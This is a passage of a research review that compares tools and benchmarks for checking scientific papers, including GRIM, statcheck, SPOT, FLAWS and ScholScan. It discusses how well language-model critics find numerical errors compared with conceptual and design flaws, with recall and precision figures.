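The reported mean is therefore impossible. In general, a mean M with two decimal places from N whole-number scores is possible only if some whole number S satisfies

(M − 0.005) × N ≤ S < (M + 0.005) × N

For a mean of 5.19 and 28 people, S would have to be at least 145.18 and below 145.46.

Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They could apply the test to only 71. About half of those (36) appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

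The test has little power in large samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random decimals would fail 72% of the time. With 80 people, it would fail 20% of the time. With 100 or more, every mean reported to two decimals passes, even if it is wrong.

A correct mean can also fail the test if the person applying it misunderstands how the mean was calculated. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, describes a dispute over experiments on whether men respond to the scent of women's sexual arousal. A critic judged several means impossible, assuming that each participant had given one rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and with the larger denominators some of those means became possible. Similarly,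 the mean of 5.19 in the example above would be possible if each of the 28 scores were the average of three whole-number ratings, because there would be 84 ratings in all and 436/84 rounds to 5.19.

The commentary lists further sources of false alarms, including ages recorded in fractions of a year, missing participants and unusual rounding. In one trial with 40 patients per group, two reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 failed the test. The nearest possible totals give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775, so rounding the halves down would produce both reported figures. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values. GRIM's arithmetic is certain, but its result depends on details of scoring and sample size that a paper may not state clearly.

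### Recomputing p-values

A program called statcheck, described in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), similarly checks statistical tests. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, such as "t(28) = 2.10, p = .045". It then recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom and compares it with the reported one. It classifies a mismatch as gross if it changes whether the result is significant.

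Statcheck allows for rounding. For "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" it computes a p-value of .055, so the reported "p < .05" looks like an error. But a t-value reported as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because the lowest of these is below .05, statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on eight psychology journals and extracted about 258,000 results from 16,695 articles. Half of these articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Among individual results, the rates were 9.7% and 1.4%, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. When statcheck flags a result, the mistake could be in the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value.

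Researchers disagree about statcheck's accuracy. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), a study by the group behind the program, found that it caught 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies, depending on settings and assumptions, with an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt analyzed the group's data and reached much lower figures. Among 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29 inconsistencies, raised 19 false alarms and missed an estimated 27. By the measures used for critics, its precision was 60% and its recall 52%.

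Much of this difference comes from which tests each side counts. Statcheck failed to read 435 of the 1,120 tests. Schmidt's estimate of the misses appears to include errors in those tests, while the higher figures seem to describe only the results that the program could read. High overall accuracy is also easy to achieve, because only about 5% of the tests were inconsistent, so a program that never flagged anything would be about 95% accurate.

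Statcheck is less reliable at reading results than at checking them. In the original study, it read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, and missed many that were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings of text and found that it missed a result if a semicolon replaced a comma. It also misidentified many other statistics as chi-square. Böschen considers language models promising for extracting results, but not a replacement for a knowledgeable reader.

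Schmidt considers statcheck's inability to handle corrected p-values its most serious problem, and better reading would not fix it. The program flagged 18 results in one of Schmidt's own papers. Four were real mistakes, and most of the other 14 were properly corrected p-values. The 2017 validity study reports that corrections are more common than its authors had first estimated, but finds that they do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology.

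Line 4 of the invented study passes statcheck despite the flawed analysis, because a t-value of 2.10 with 28 degrees of freedom does give a p-value of .045. If the researchers had fixed the flaw by applying the Bonferroni correction and reporting p = .90, statcheck would have flagged the result as a gross inconsistency. The program checks whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other, not whether the researchers chose the right test.

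### What to expect if the skill transfers

An impossible mean or a p-value that doesn't match its test statistic resembles a wrong step in a derivation. The error is in one or a few written numbers, a reader can find it by calculation, and it is an error whatever the paper concludes. Critics trained on mathematics have practiced this kind of checking, so their skill should transfer best to errors that a reader can find by recalculating the reported numbers.

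Transfer should be weakest for missing controls and overstated conclusions. To notice a missing control, a critic has to think of another explanation for the result and know the field well enough to judge whether it is plausible. Checking mathematical solutions gives little practice at either. Transfer should be intermediate for uncorrected multiple comparisons, since the numbers are on the page but the critic has to know from statistical practice that they need correcting.

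Part of this ordering may be wrong. A critic of proofs constantly checks whether a conclusion follows from what came before, and an overstated conclusion fails that check. If training on mathematics teaches this as a general habit, critics could improve at spotting overstatement more than predicted. They would still have no obvious way to learn which controls an experiment needs.

The prediction is about gains from training, not raw scores. Suppose a critic with no training in mathematical critique finds 30 of 100 numerical errors and 30 of 100 missing controls. If an otherwise identical critic with that training finds 50 of the numerical errors and 33 of the missing controls, with similar precision, that fits the prediction. If it finds 50 of each, the prediction is wrong, and the skill is more general than the comparison of the two kinds of error suggests.

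## Which real errors in published papers do models find?

Testing whether critics find numerical errors more easily than missing controls requires papers with known flaws of both kinds. One source is papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 such errors from 83 papers in ten fields.

### How SPOT's errors were chosen

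The errors come from two places. WithdrarXiv is a dataset of about 14,000 papers that their authors withdrew from arXiv, with the comments they left when doing so. PubPeer is a website where readers anonymously discuss problems in published papers. Son and colleagues narrowed this material in four steps:

- GPT-4o kept only comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. This left 1,855 cases from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer.
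- GPT-4o then removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material, such as another paper, a dataset or code. The researchers also restricted the set to recent papers, mostly from 2024 onward, so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. This left 58 and 215 cases.
- The researchers kept a PubPeer case only if the paper's authors had replied and acknowledged the mistake. They treated a withdrawal from arXiv as an admission.
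- Two groups of annotators checked the remaining cases by hand and confirmed that each error was visible in the archived paper.

The original authors published corrections for 59 of the 91 errors and retracted papers over the other 32. Most of the papers (76 of 83) have only one recorded error. The papers average about 12,900 tokens and 18 images, so a critic has far more to read than in a ProcessBench solution.

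Each model received a paper's text and images and had to report only flaws that undermine the paper's scientific validity, with a location and description for each. A reported flaw counts as correct if its location matches that of a recorded error and GPT-4.1 judges that the two descriptions refer to the same problem. All other reported flaws count as false, because Son and colleagues treat their list of errors as complete.

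Even a critic that found all 91 errors would have a precision of only 27% (91/340) if it also raised three true but unlisted objections per paper.

### Scores from 2025, by type of error

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models that Son and colleagues tested. It found 21.1% of the recorded errors (recall), and 6.1% of its objections matched a recorded error (precision). Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision, and no other model found more than 6% of the errors. All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a historical baseline.

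The models differed greatly in which errors they found. The table gives the percentage of each type that four of them found within four attempts:

| Type of error | Errors | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 | 67.5 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Duplicated figure | 27 | 0 | 5.5 | 34.9 | 41.1 |
| Mismatch between text, tables and figures | 18 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 19.2 |
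| Statistical reporting | 4 | 88.4 | 57.7 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mislabeled material | 3 | 62.7 | 0 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| Experimental setup | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers come from the appendix to Son and colleagues' paper. The main text has slightly different ones, including 62.6% for o3 on equations and proofs and 44.4% for GPT-4.1 on duplicated figures.

The bottom row contains only two errors, so o3's failure to find either is weak evidence that its skill in mathematics did not carry over to experiments. If o3 had the same 67.5% chance of finding each of them as it had with equations, it would still miss both about one time in ten (0.325² ≈ 0.11). The high score for statistical reporting fits the prediction that skill in mathematics helps most with errors in reported numbers, but it comes from only four errors.

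The contrast between equations and figures is based on many more cases, but it has little to do with empirical critique. Finding a duplicated figure, where the same image is presented as two different results, requires comparing pictures, which a critic could do without understanding the experiment. The gap may therefore come from the models' vision. o3 did benefit from images, since its recall on 48 errors that a reader can detect from the text alone fell from 34.6% to 25.7% when the researchers removed the figures. But using a figure to follow an argument is probably easier than noticing that two of 18 images match.

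Mismatches between text, tables and figures are more informative about transfer. The four models' scores range from 1.5% to 67.5% on equations but from 19.2% to 36.5% on mismatches. o3 did much better than Claude in mathematics but no better at cross-checking a paper's results. This is some evidence against transfer, although vision affects these scores too, since only two of the mismatches are among the 48 text-only errors.

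The models could recognize some of the errors they missed but failed to find them in a long paper. For 36 errors outside equations and proofs, Son and colleagues gave the models only the page with the error, and recall rose by 8.5 percentage points for o3 and 13.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why the list has so few design flaws

SPOT's filters favor errors that resemble a wrong step in a derivation. A missing control has no location for a comment to point to. An unfair comparison may be apparent only to someone who knows how other researchers tune the standard method, and the paper's authors may never agree that it was unfair. Each filter makes sense because Son and colleagues wanted errors that nobody disputes, but most of the undisputed errors in a paper are not errors of design.

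The mix of errors in the dataset also does not show how common each type is, because duplicated figures dominated it at first and the researchers removed many of them. Nobody seems to know the true mix, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) leaves the same question open for psychology papers.

### What the models objected to instead

Experts also examined o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's objections to a few of the papers. One was a mathematics paper about configuration spaces, which describe the possible arrangements of points in a space. Its authors had withdrawn it because a gap in the arguments for two theorems invalidated most of the paper. Both models criticized only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect.

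Their criticisms of that section were also wrong. o3 objected to the use of the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, although the paper had applied it correctly. Son and colleagues note that this use is very rare online, and that the formula can look different from the equivalent usual version. Gemini relied on a false claim about another calculation. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, a critic could expose the false formula by trying one angle. Research mathematics is closer to empirical research because checking a step often requires specialist knowledge.

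In a second mathematics paper, a theorem relied on a hidden assumption and so held only under an extra condition. Converting the PDF to text had dropped some symbols from the equations, and both models reported the missing symbols as the authors' mistakes. When the researchers corrected the text, o3 reported no errors.

The materials science papers are better evidence about empirical critique. In a paper on making porous materials, the recorded errors were mislabeled samples, but o3 mostly criticized the experiments and conclusions. It objected that the reported yields relied on an uncalibrated measurement, although the authors had confirmed them with a second method. It also objected that a claim of exceptional performance lacked a proper comparison, but the comparison was in the supplementary material, which o3 had not received. The expert found that all of o3's objections to this paper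 sounded plausible but came from misunderstood or missing information.

o3 did much better on a paper arguing that human emissions of carbon dioxide have a negligible effect on the climate. The recorded error was in a formula for the warming influence of extra carbon dioxide:

F = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

o3 found that the author had used a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the correct formula gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square meter, while the mistaken one gives 5.35 × 0.301, or about 1.6.

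The model also objected that the paper confuses the few years a carbon dioxide molecule typically stays in the air with the much longer time that an increase in the total persists. This is a standard correction in climate science, and it undermines the paper's argument more than the logarithm does. SPOT's scoring counts the objection as a false positive. In the mathematics and materials science papers, Son and colleagues saw only one genuine error missing from their list, a wrong unit, but the climate example suggests that SPOT also counts other valid objections as false positives.

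This was real empirical critique, but o3 may have been repeating well-known rebuttals of a well-known argument. It had no such rebuttals to draw on for the porous materials, so the difference between the two cases could reflect knowledge of the subject more than general skill at judging evidence.

### Papers withdrawn from arXiv

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used the WithdrarXiv papers on a larger scale. They selected 1,225 papers whose withdrawal comments clearly stated an error, and tested five models on 245 of them. About half of the test papers were in mathematics and 29% in physics. Only ten came from subjects other than mathematics, physics and computer science, such as biology, statistics and economics. Like Son and colleagues, Zhang and Abernethy excluded problems that a reader was unlikely to detect from the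 paper alone, including bugs in code and unreliable raw data.

Each model could report up to five problems per paper. It scored a hit if both judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that one of these reports described the error the authors had stated. o3 scored a hit on 48.2% of the papers when it read PDFs and 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source, the code used to typeset a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.2% with PDFs. A model's score can depend heavily on the file format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.0% with PDFs, reporting no problems in almost two-thirds of them, but 24.1% with LaTeX.

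o3's hit rate here is more than twice its recall on SPOT. The difference probably comes in part from the papers, since these are mostly mathematical and the set excludes the duplicated figures that o3 always missed. Scoring differs as well, because a hit does not require a matching location. Some of these papers go back to 2007, so the models may have seen them in training, although Zhang and Abernethy consider it unlikely that the models memorized them.

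The choice of judge made a large difference. o3's hit rate on PDFs would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 as the only judge. In one case, the authors had withdrawn a paper over an error in equation 13, and a critic had reported a missing factor in an equation without giving its number. Gemini accepted the match on the grounds that this was "extremely likely" to be equation 13.

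Precision for the same o3 reports also depends on the scoring rule. o3 made about 1,180 reports on the 245 papers and scored 118 hits. If only one report per hit matched the stated error, its precision against the record was about 10%. When the judges checked each report against the paper to decide whether it described a real problem, both accepted 29.5% on average, and Gemini alone accepted 55.0%.

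The true figure is uncertain because no experts checked the reports, but it is probably above 10%, since withdrawn papers can contain errors other than the stated one. *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of planted errors, gives these other errors as the main weakness of using withdrawn papers.

### Why another study found 83% precision

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for objective mistakes, defined as those with a clear right or wrong answer, in 2,500 published AI papers. GPT-5 listed possible mistakes in each paper, then a second GPT-5 pass removed suspected false positives. The researchers checked all 316 possible mistakes that the system had flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

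This is almost 14 times o3's precision on SPOT, but the two studies count different things:

| Study | Critic | An objection is correct if | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | it matches an error that the paper's authors admitted | 6.1% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | o3 | two language models judge it a real problem | 29.5% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 with a second pass | a human annotator confirms any objective mistake | 83.2% |

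Much of the difference comes from what counts as an error. SPOT includes only errors that led to a correction or retraction, whereas Bianchi and colleagues accepted minor mistakes, such as a wrong cross-reference or a paper that reports 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Their annotators considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning that they could change a result, affect its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. If only those counted, precision would be 86/316, or 27%. Even that is probably higher than for typical papers, because the researchers chose the 60 papers from those in which the system had flagged at least one substantive mistake.

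Another part of the difference in precision comes from how objections that aren't on any list of known errors are judged. A correct objection that nobody had raised before lowers precision on SPOT but raises it in Bianchi and colleagues' study. Their method is fairer to the critic, but they annotated the claims themselves. Because they had built the system and were checking claims that came with its supporting arguments, independent experts might have confirmed fewer.

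GPT-5 was also a newer model than o3, and the second pass was meant to remove false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues did not report precision without the second pass, so its contribution is unclear. Many of the remaining false alarms came from unusual notation or errors in reading the PDF. In one case, the software dropped a square root sign and turned a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n.

The 83% applies to only a small part of empirical critique. The researchers excluded experimental design choices from both passes, and 54% of the mistakes flagged across the 2,500 papers were in mathematics or formulas. Catching some of the others required outside knowledge. For example, GPT-5 noticed without a search tool that a paper had listed a dataset as having 30 million sentence pairs when it has about 0.3 million. But checking a stated fact like this doesn't require judging whether an experiment supports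 its conclusion.

None of these studies tests critics on papers that experts have certified as sound, so none can penalize false alarms the way ProcessBench does with correct solutions. False alarms are a real risk with weaker models. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles they were given from eight journals. Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every article. A manual check of some of these claims found that they ranged from false to minor to plausible.

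### Newer models in 2026

Models have since become much better at finding SPOT's mathematical errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the benchmark's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. The model found 55.2% of the 29 errors when it read each paper once. Their own system, PAT, found 89.7%. It divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computation, and has a final agent combine the reports.

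Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the 21.1% from 2025, but that was o3's recall on all types of error. Its 33.6% on equation and proof errors in a single attempt is a closer comparison. The newer test also used a more flexible grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the recorded error, and one of the researchers checked its decisions. Because there were so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 55.2% is wide, from about 38% to 72%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

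PAT's score calls for more caution because its final agent uses Google search, which could turn up a withdrawal notice. Zhang and Abernethy had denied their models web access for this reason. Jayaram and colleagues argue that if arXiv ran a single model call on every submission, it would catch more than half of such errors before publication. But the test does not measure precision, so it does not show how many false objections authors would also have to deal with.

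Even within mathematics, errors are harder to find in research papers than in short proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, the verifiers found roughly 60% of the recorded errors in research papers and around 90% of the wrong steps in competition-level proofs, with eight attempts in both cases. If a critic does worse on empirical papers than on ProcessBench, some of the drop may therefore come from moving to full-length research papers. Comparing equation errors with design flaws within papers, as SPOT tries to do, avoids this problem.

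The critic's task also matters. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used withdrawn papers from Zhang and Abernethy's test set to test four systems that write general peer reviews. The best, built on Claude Sonnet 4, mentioned the exact error stated in the withdrawal comment in 16.1% of cases and a similar problem in 26.1%. These systems used older models and wrote whole reviews instead of only searching for errors. Vague withdrawal comments also lowered their match rates. When one comment mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9", the judge rejected a review that had questioned whether that lemma was correct.

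For empirical flaws, the evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. Google offered authors a version of PAT that also looked for confounding factors and missing comparisons, to use before they submitted papers to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey, 31% said they had run new experiments because of its review. Some of those experiments probably fixed real weaknesses, but authors may have run others because they expected human reviewers to ask for them. Only 65% of respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

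In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts who read AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals also describe specific successes. AI reviewers noticed a mismatch in timing and an inconsistent projection method in one paper. In another, an AI reviewer pointed out that a comparison was trivial because adding COVID deaths guaranteed an increase. This last objection is clearly empirical critique, since the comparison would show nothing even if all the numbers were correct. The experts' remarks are about individual papers, so they cannot show how often the same models miss such flaws.

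## What do errors planted in papers show?

SPOT relied on mistakes that authors had admitted, which left it with only two errors of experimental setup. Planting errors avoids this limit, because researchers can choose the type and number of mistakes they put into a sound paper, and they know where each one is. In principle, they could add 100 numerical errors to a set of papers, remove 100 controls from the same papers, and compare how many of each type of flaw a critic finds. No benchmark here does exactly that, but several sort their errors by type.

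### How FLAWS breaks a claim

*FLAWS* starts from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each planted errors in the same way:

- The model listed the paper's main falsifiable claims.
- For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported the claim. The prompt asked for a subtle, realistic mistake that a reader could identify from the text alone.
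- A fresh copy of the model discarded edits that did not introduce a real error, which removed about 1%.
- The model then discarded easy errors. It removed those that it expected a model to find more than about 20% of the time, then searched each altered paper and removed the errors it found.
- The researchers compiled the altered papers as PDFs and kept one error per paper from each planting model.

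This left 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5.

One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to review each other's work. Conference software assigns papers by a similarity score, and in the original formula a reviewer's bid on a paper doubles that score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. If the score without a bid is 0.26, a bid originally raised it to 0.52 but now raises it to 0.36. The new formula gives bids much less influence, so it no longer supports the paper's claim that colluders can get assigned up to 30% of their group's papers.

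The critic reads the PDF and quotes up to ten passages that contain serious errors, with the most serious first. A program compares each quotation with the passages that the planted error affects:

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage)

If the longer passage has 30 words and the two differ by nine changes, the similarity is 0.7. The critic is counted as having found the error if any similarity is above 0.5, or if a language model judges that a quotation matches.

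The score does not depend on the critic's explanation. The affected passages also include unedited sentences that the edit undermines, such as the one giving the 30% figure. A critic could therefore get credit for quoting that sentence while objecting to something else.

### Why the scores are low

GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses, 19.2% within three and 9.0% with its first guess. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2% within ten, and the other three models found between 19.8% and 23.4%. Some of this gap comes from the number of guesses, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically quoted nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted four.

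Human annotators judged 53 of the 59 planted Gemini errors and 57 of the 59 planted GPT-5 errors to be genuine. The automatic scoring matched the human verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where two annotators agreed.

However, the difficulty filter makes the scores much lower than they would be on a random sample of planted errors. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed it. GPT-5's score of 39.1% therefore covers only the errors left after the easy ones were removed. Zubeldia and colleagues did not filter their planted errors this way, and they report that GPT-5.5 found between 60.5% and 81.1% of them, depending on the papers and the prompt. GPT-5.5 is newer and the errors are different, so the filter explains only part of the gap.

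The filter also provides a comparison by type of error. These are the shares that each planting model found when it searched for its own errors:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or proof | 53% of 459 | 61% of 960 |
| Assumptions | 63% of 614 | 44% of 1,476 |
| Implementation | 39% of 74 | 33% of 157 |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 34% of 139 | 33% of 353 |

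Both models found errors in algorithms and proofs much more often than errors of analysis. This is consistent with models being better at checking derivations than at judging evidence. But GPT-5 found wrong assumptions, which are conceptual errors, more often than any other type.

The comparison is rough because the models assigned the error types themselves and had already removed the errors they classed as easy. GPT-5 removed about 96% of its implementation errors this way, so the 74 left in the table are probably unusually hard.

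### Invalid p-values and reversed trends

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Two open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then wrote ordinary reviews. The table gives the shares of three types of error that they found when they read only the text:

| Planted error | Example | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
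|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value | A "significant" improvement now has p = 0.08 | 67% | 28% |
| Numerical contradiction | The abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5×, the results 2.25× | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy now falls with depth, but the tables show it rising | 0% | 0% |

Alharbi also strengthened some claims, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Other edits reversed the logic of a method, for example by changing it from using separate data for training and testing to using the same data for both. Pixtral-Large found both types of error less often than numerical contradictions, so its detection rate for each was below 36%.

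These results partly fit the expectation that checkable errors are easier to find, but the reversed trends are an exception. Neither model found any of them, although a reader can catch one by looking at a table, without knowing the field. The invalid p-values may have been easier because the conflict is within one sentence. A reader has to know the convention that p = 0.08 is not significant, but doesn't have to search the paper or calculate anything. For these models, the distance between two conflicting statements may have mattered more than whether the error was mathematical.

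The models could also find more errors than they reported. Prompting them to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised the share they found from 12.1% to 22.2%, across all error types and input formats. Both models are well behind the strongest of 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of what current critics can do.

### ScholScan's low scores for calculation

The results are different on ScholScan, a benchmark that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not Search, but Scan*. It has 1,800 questions about errors in 715 papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted some of the errors in accepted papers and took others from public reviews of rejected ones. Ten experts then checked 3,500 candidate questions and discarded almost half. A question can name a type of problem, such as a measurement issue in the methods section, but it doesn't identify the specific problem.

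In one calculation error, a paper reports concentrating a sample 200-fold but treats 200 microliters of the concentrate as equivalent to 20 milliliters of the original, when the correct figure is 40 milliliters (200 × 200 microliters). In a generalization error, a paper applies findings from one narrow strain of diabetic mice to all patients.

Scores run from 0 to 100. They combine finding the error with citing the right evidence and giving the right reasoning, and they fall quickly if a critic lists unrelated errors. Two unrelated errors reduce the score by 19%, and four reduce it by 85%. When the models read the papers as page images, the scores included:

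| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and formulas | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Research design | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Sampling and generalization | 28.2 | 35.7 |
| Data handling | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Inference and conclusions | 25.3 | 14.7 |

Both models did much better on overgeneralization than on calculation errors. These raw scores count against the simpler idea that models most easily find errors a reader can recalculate, though they do not test the earlier prediction about gains from training. Overgeneralization may be easier to spot because a phrase like "all patients" stands out, whereas a miscalculated number looks like any other until somebody checks it.

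Calculation may be difficult partly because models have to read numbers and formulas from an image. Text input does not solve this, because the conversion software damaged formulas and tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 on calculation with text input but 34.2 on research design.

Li and colleagues also correlated eight models' scores on different types of error, which is close to the comparison across models that otherwise seems to be missing from the literature. With image input, scores on calculation errors had consistently low correlations with scores on the other types, and the researchers concluded that mathematical reasoning is a relatively distinct skill.

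These correlations are "low" only in a relative sense. In the published scores, the rank correlation is about 0.77 between calculation and faulty conclusions, and 0.68 between calculation and research design, so models that found more calculation errors also tended to find more conceptual ones. Differences in general ability could easily produce that pattern, since the eight models range from GPT-5 to small open models that scored close to zero on almost everything.

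### How instructions change the comparison

The type of error a critic finds most easily can depend on the prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 two prompts for the same set of machine-learning papers. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, the model found 40.0% of the planted mathematical errors and 66.7% of the general issues. A 978-line prompt with detailed checking instructions raised these figures to 77.8% and 68.9%. A critic that finds a smaller share of mathematical errors than of general issues may simply not have checked the mathematics.

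Tools also help with some types of error more than others. On astrophysics papers, the researchers compared a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, which used the same model and long prompt but could also execute programs, and wrote 21 Python scripts. With Claude Code, recall rose from 79.1% to 91.1% on numerical errors and from 55.0% to 71.4% on mathematics, but did not improve on general issues.

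High recall on mathematics came with many false alarms. The strongest systems' mathematical objections to unaltered papers were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. These rates are not strictly comparable because computer algebra checked the mathematical objections, while language models judged the general ones and may have been more lenient. Still, they show that recall alone can overstate a critic's mathematical skill.

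Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found that how a system reads a paper matters most for errors of reasoning. They planted mathematical edits, false claims, faulty reasoning and errors of experimental design or analysis in papers from eight fields. When a model reviewed each paper in one pass, it found 36.8% of the faulty reasoning. The OpenAIReview system raised this to 68.4% by reading one passage at a time and keeping a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. Detection of mathematical edits improved less, probably because a reader can often spot them from nearby text.

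The best combination, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of all planted errors. Some of the apparent weakness in empirical critique may therefore be difficulty keeping track of a long argument. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks, so it too has a problem with precision.

### Faulty logic and missing information

Other benchmarks concentrate on conceptual flaws. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the reasoning that supports the conclusions of nearly 150 papers. They had automatic reviewers write reports on the original and altered versions. A reviewer that noticed the flaw should have written more about soundness in its report on the altered version. Dycke and Gurevych conclude that automatic reviewers fail this test.

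Their measure shows whether a flaw affects a review, not whether the model could find the flaw if asked. The difference matters because, according to *FLAWS*, Liu and Shah found in 2023 that GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to look for errors.

*SciReview*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests models on conceptual errors that experts planted in expert-written research texts. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average. When a single false positive disqualified a whole run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. A second abstract for *SciReview* suggests that high recall can hide a reliance on surface patterns when false positives aren't penalized. The drop could also mean that GPT-5.4 reports more doubtful problems, which would lower its score under this rule even if it understood the real errors.

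Finding missing information is a harder test. LimitGen, a benchmark of missing comparisons and other limitations by Xu and colleagues, gives the critic a paper and one aspect to examine, such as its experimental design. This is easier than ordinary reviewing, where the critic must first think to look for a missing comparison. LimitGen also includes a second set of papers with limitations that human reviewers pointed out, so researchers can check whether a critic that finds planted limitations also finds these.

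Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. A first version of the test had been too easy, so Litvak deleted information as well as inserting mistakes. Together the systems found 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's disclosures about preregistration and its statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had measured things they didn't report, but none of the systems did.

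This is the clearest sign in these studies that omissions are especially hard for critics. But it is based on only seven errors, and recall on deletions can't be calculated without knowing the total number of deletions. Litvak also did not check whether the systems' comments were correct, and notes that the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that a reader can detect within one section from those that require evidence from several. Zubeldia and colleagues tested that paper's detector, which is built on a 14-billion-parameter model, on errors they had planted themselves. It found only 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 2.8% of those in machine-learning papers, too few to compare types of error.

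### Are checkable errors easier to find?

Four of the studies allow a comparison between errors that a reader can check by recalculation or cross-reference and more conceptual ones:

| Study and critic | Checkable errors | More conceptual errors | Are checkable errors easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS*, GPT-5 during filtering | Proofs 53% | Assumptions 63%, analysis 34% | Mixed |
| Alharbi, Pixtral-Large with text only | P-values 67%, numbers 36%, trends 0% | Strengthened claims and reversed logic below 36% | Yes, except for trends |
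| Li and colleagues, GPT-5 with images | Calculation 13.8 points | Design 9.7, conclusions 25.3 points | Mixed |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt on machine-learning papers | Mathematics 91%, numerics 91% | General issues 84% | Slightly |

The last row is weak evidence about empirical critique because the general issues include typos and direct contradictions but not missing controls. Across the four studies, checkable errors have at most a modest and inconsistent advantage. No study matched the two groups of errors for difficulty, so even a large advantage would not have been conclusive.

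### The contradiction an edit leaves behind

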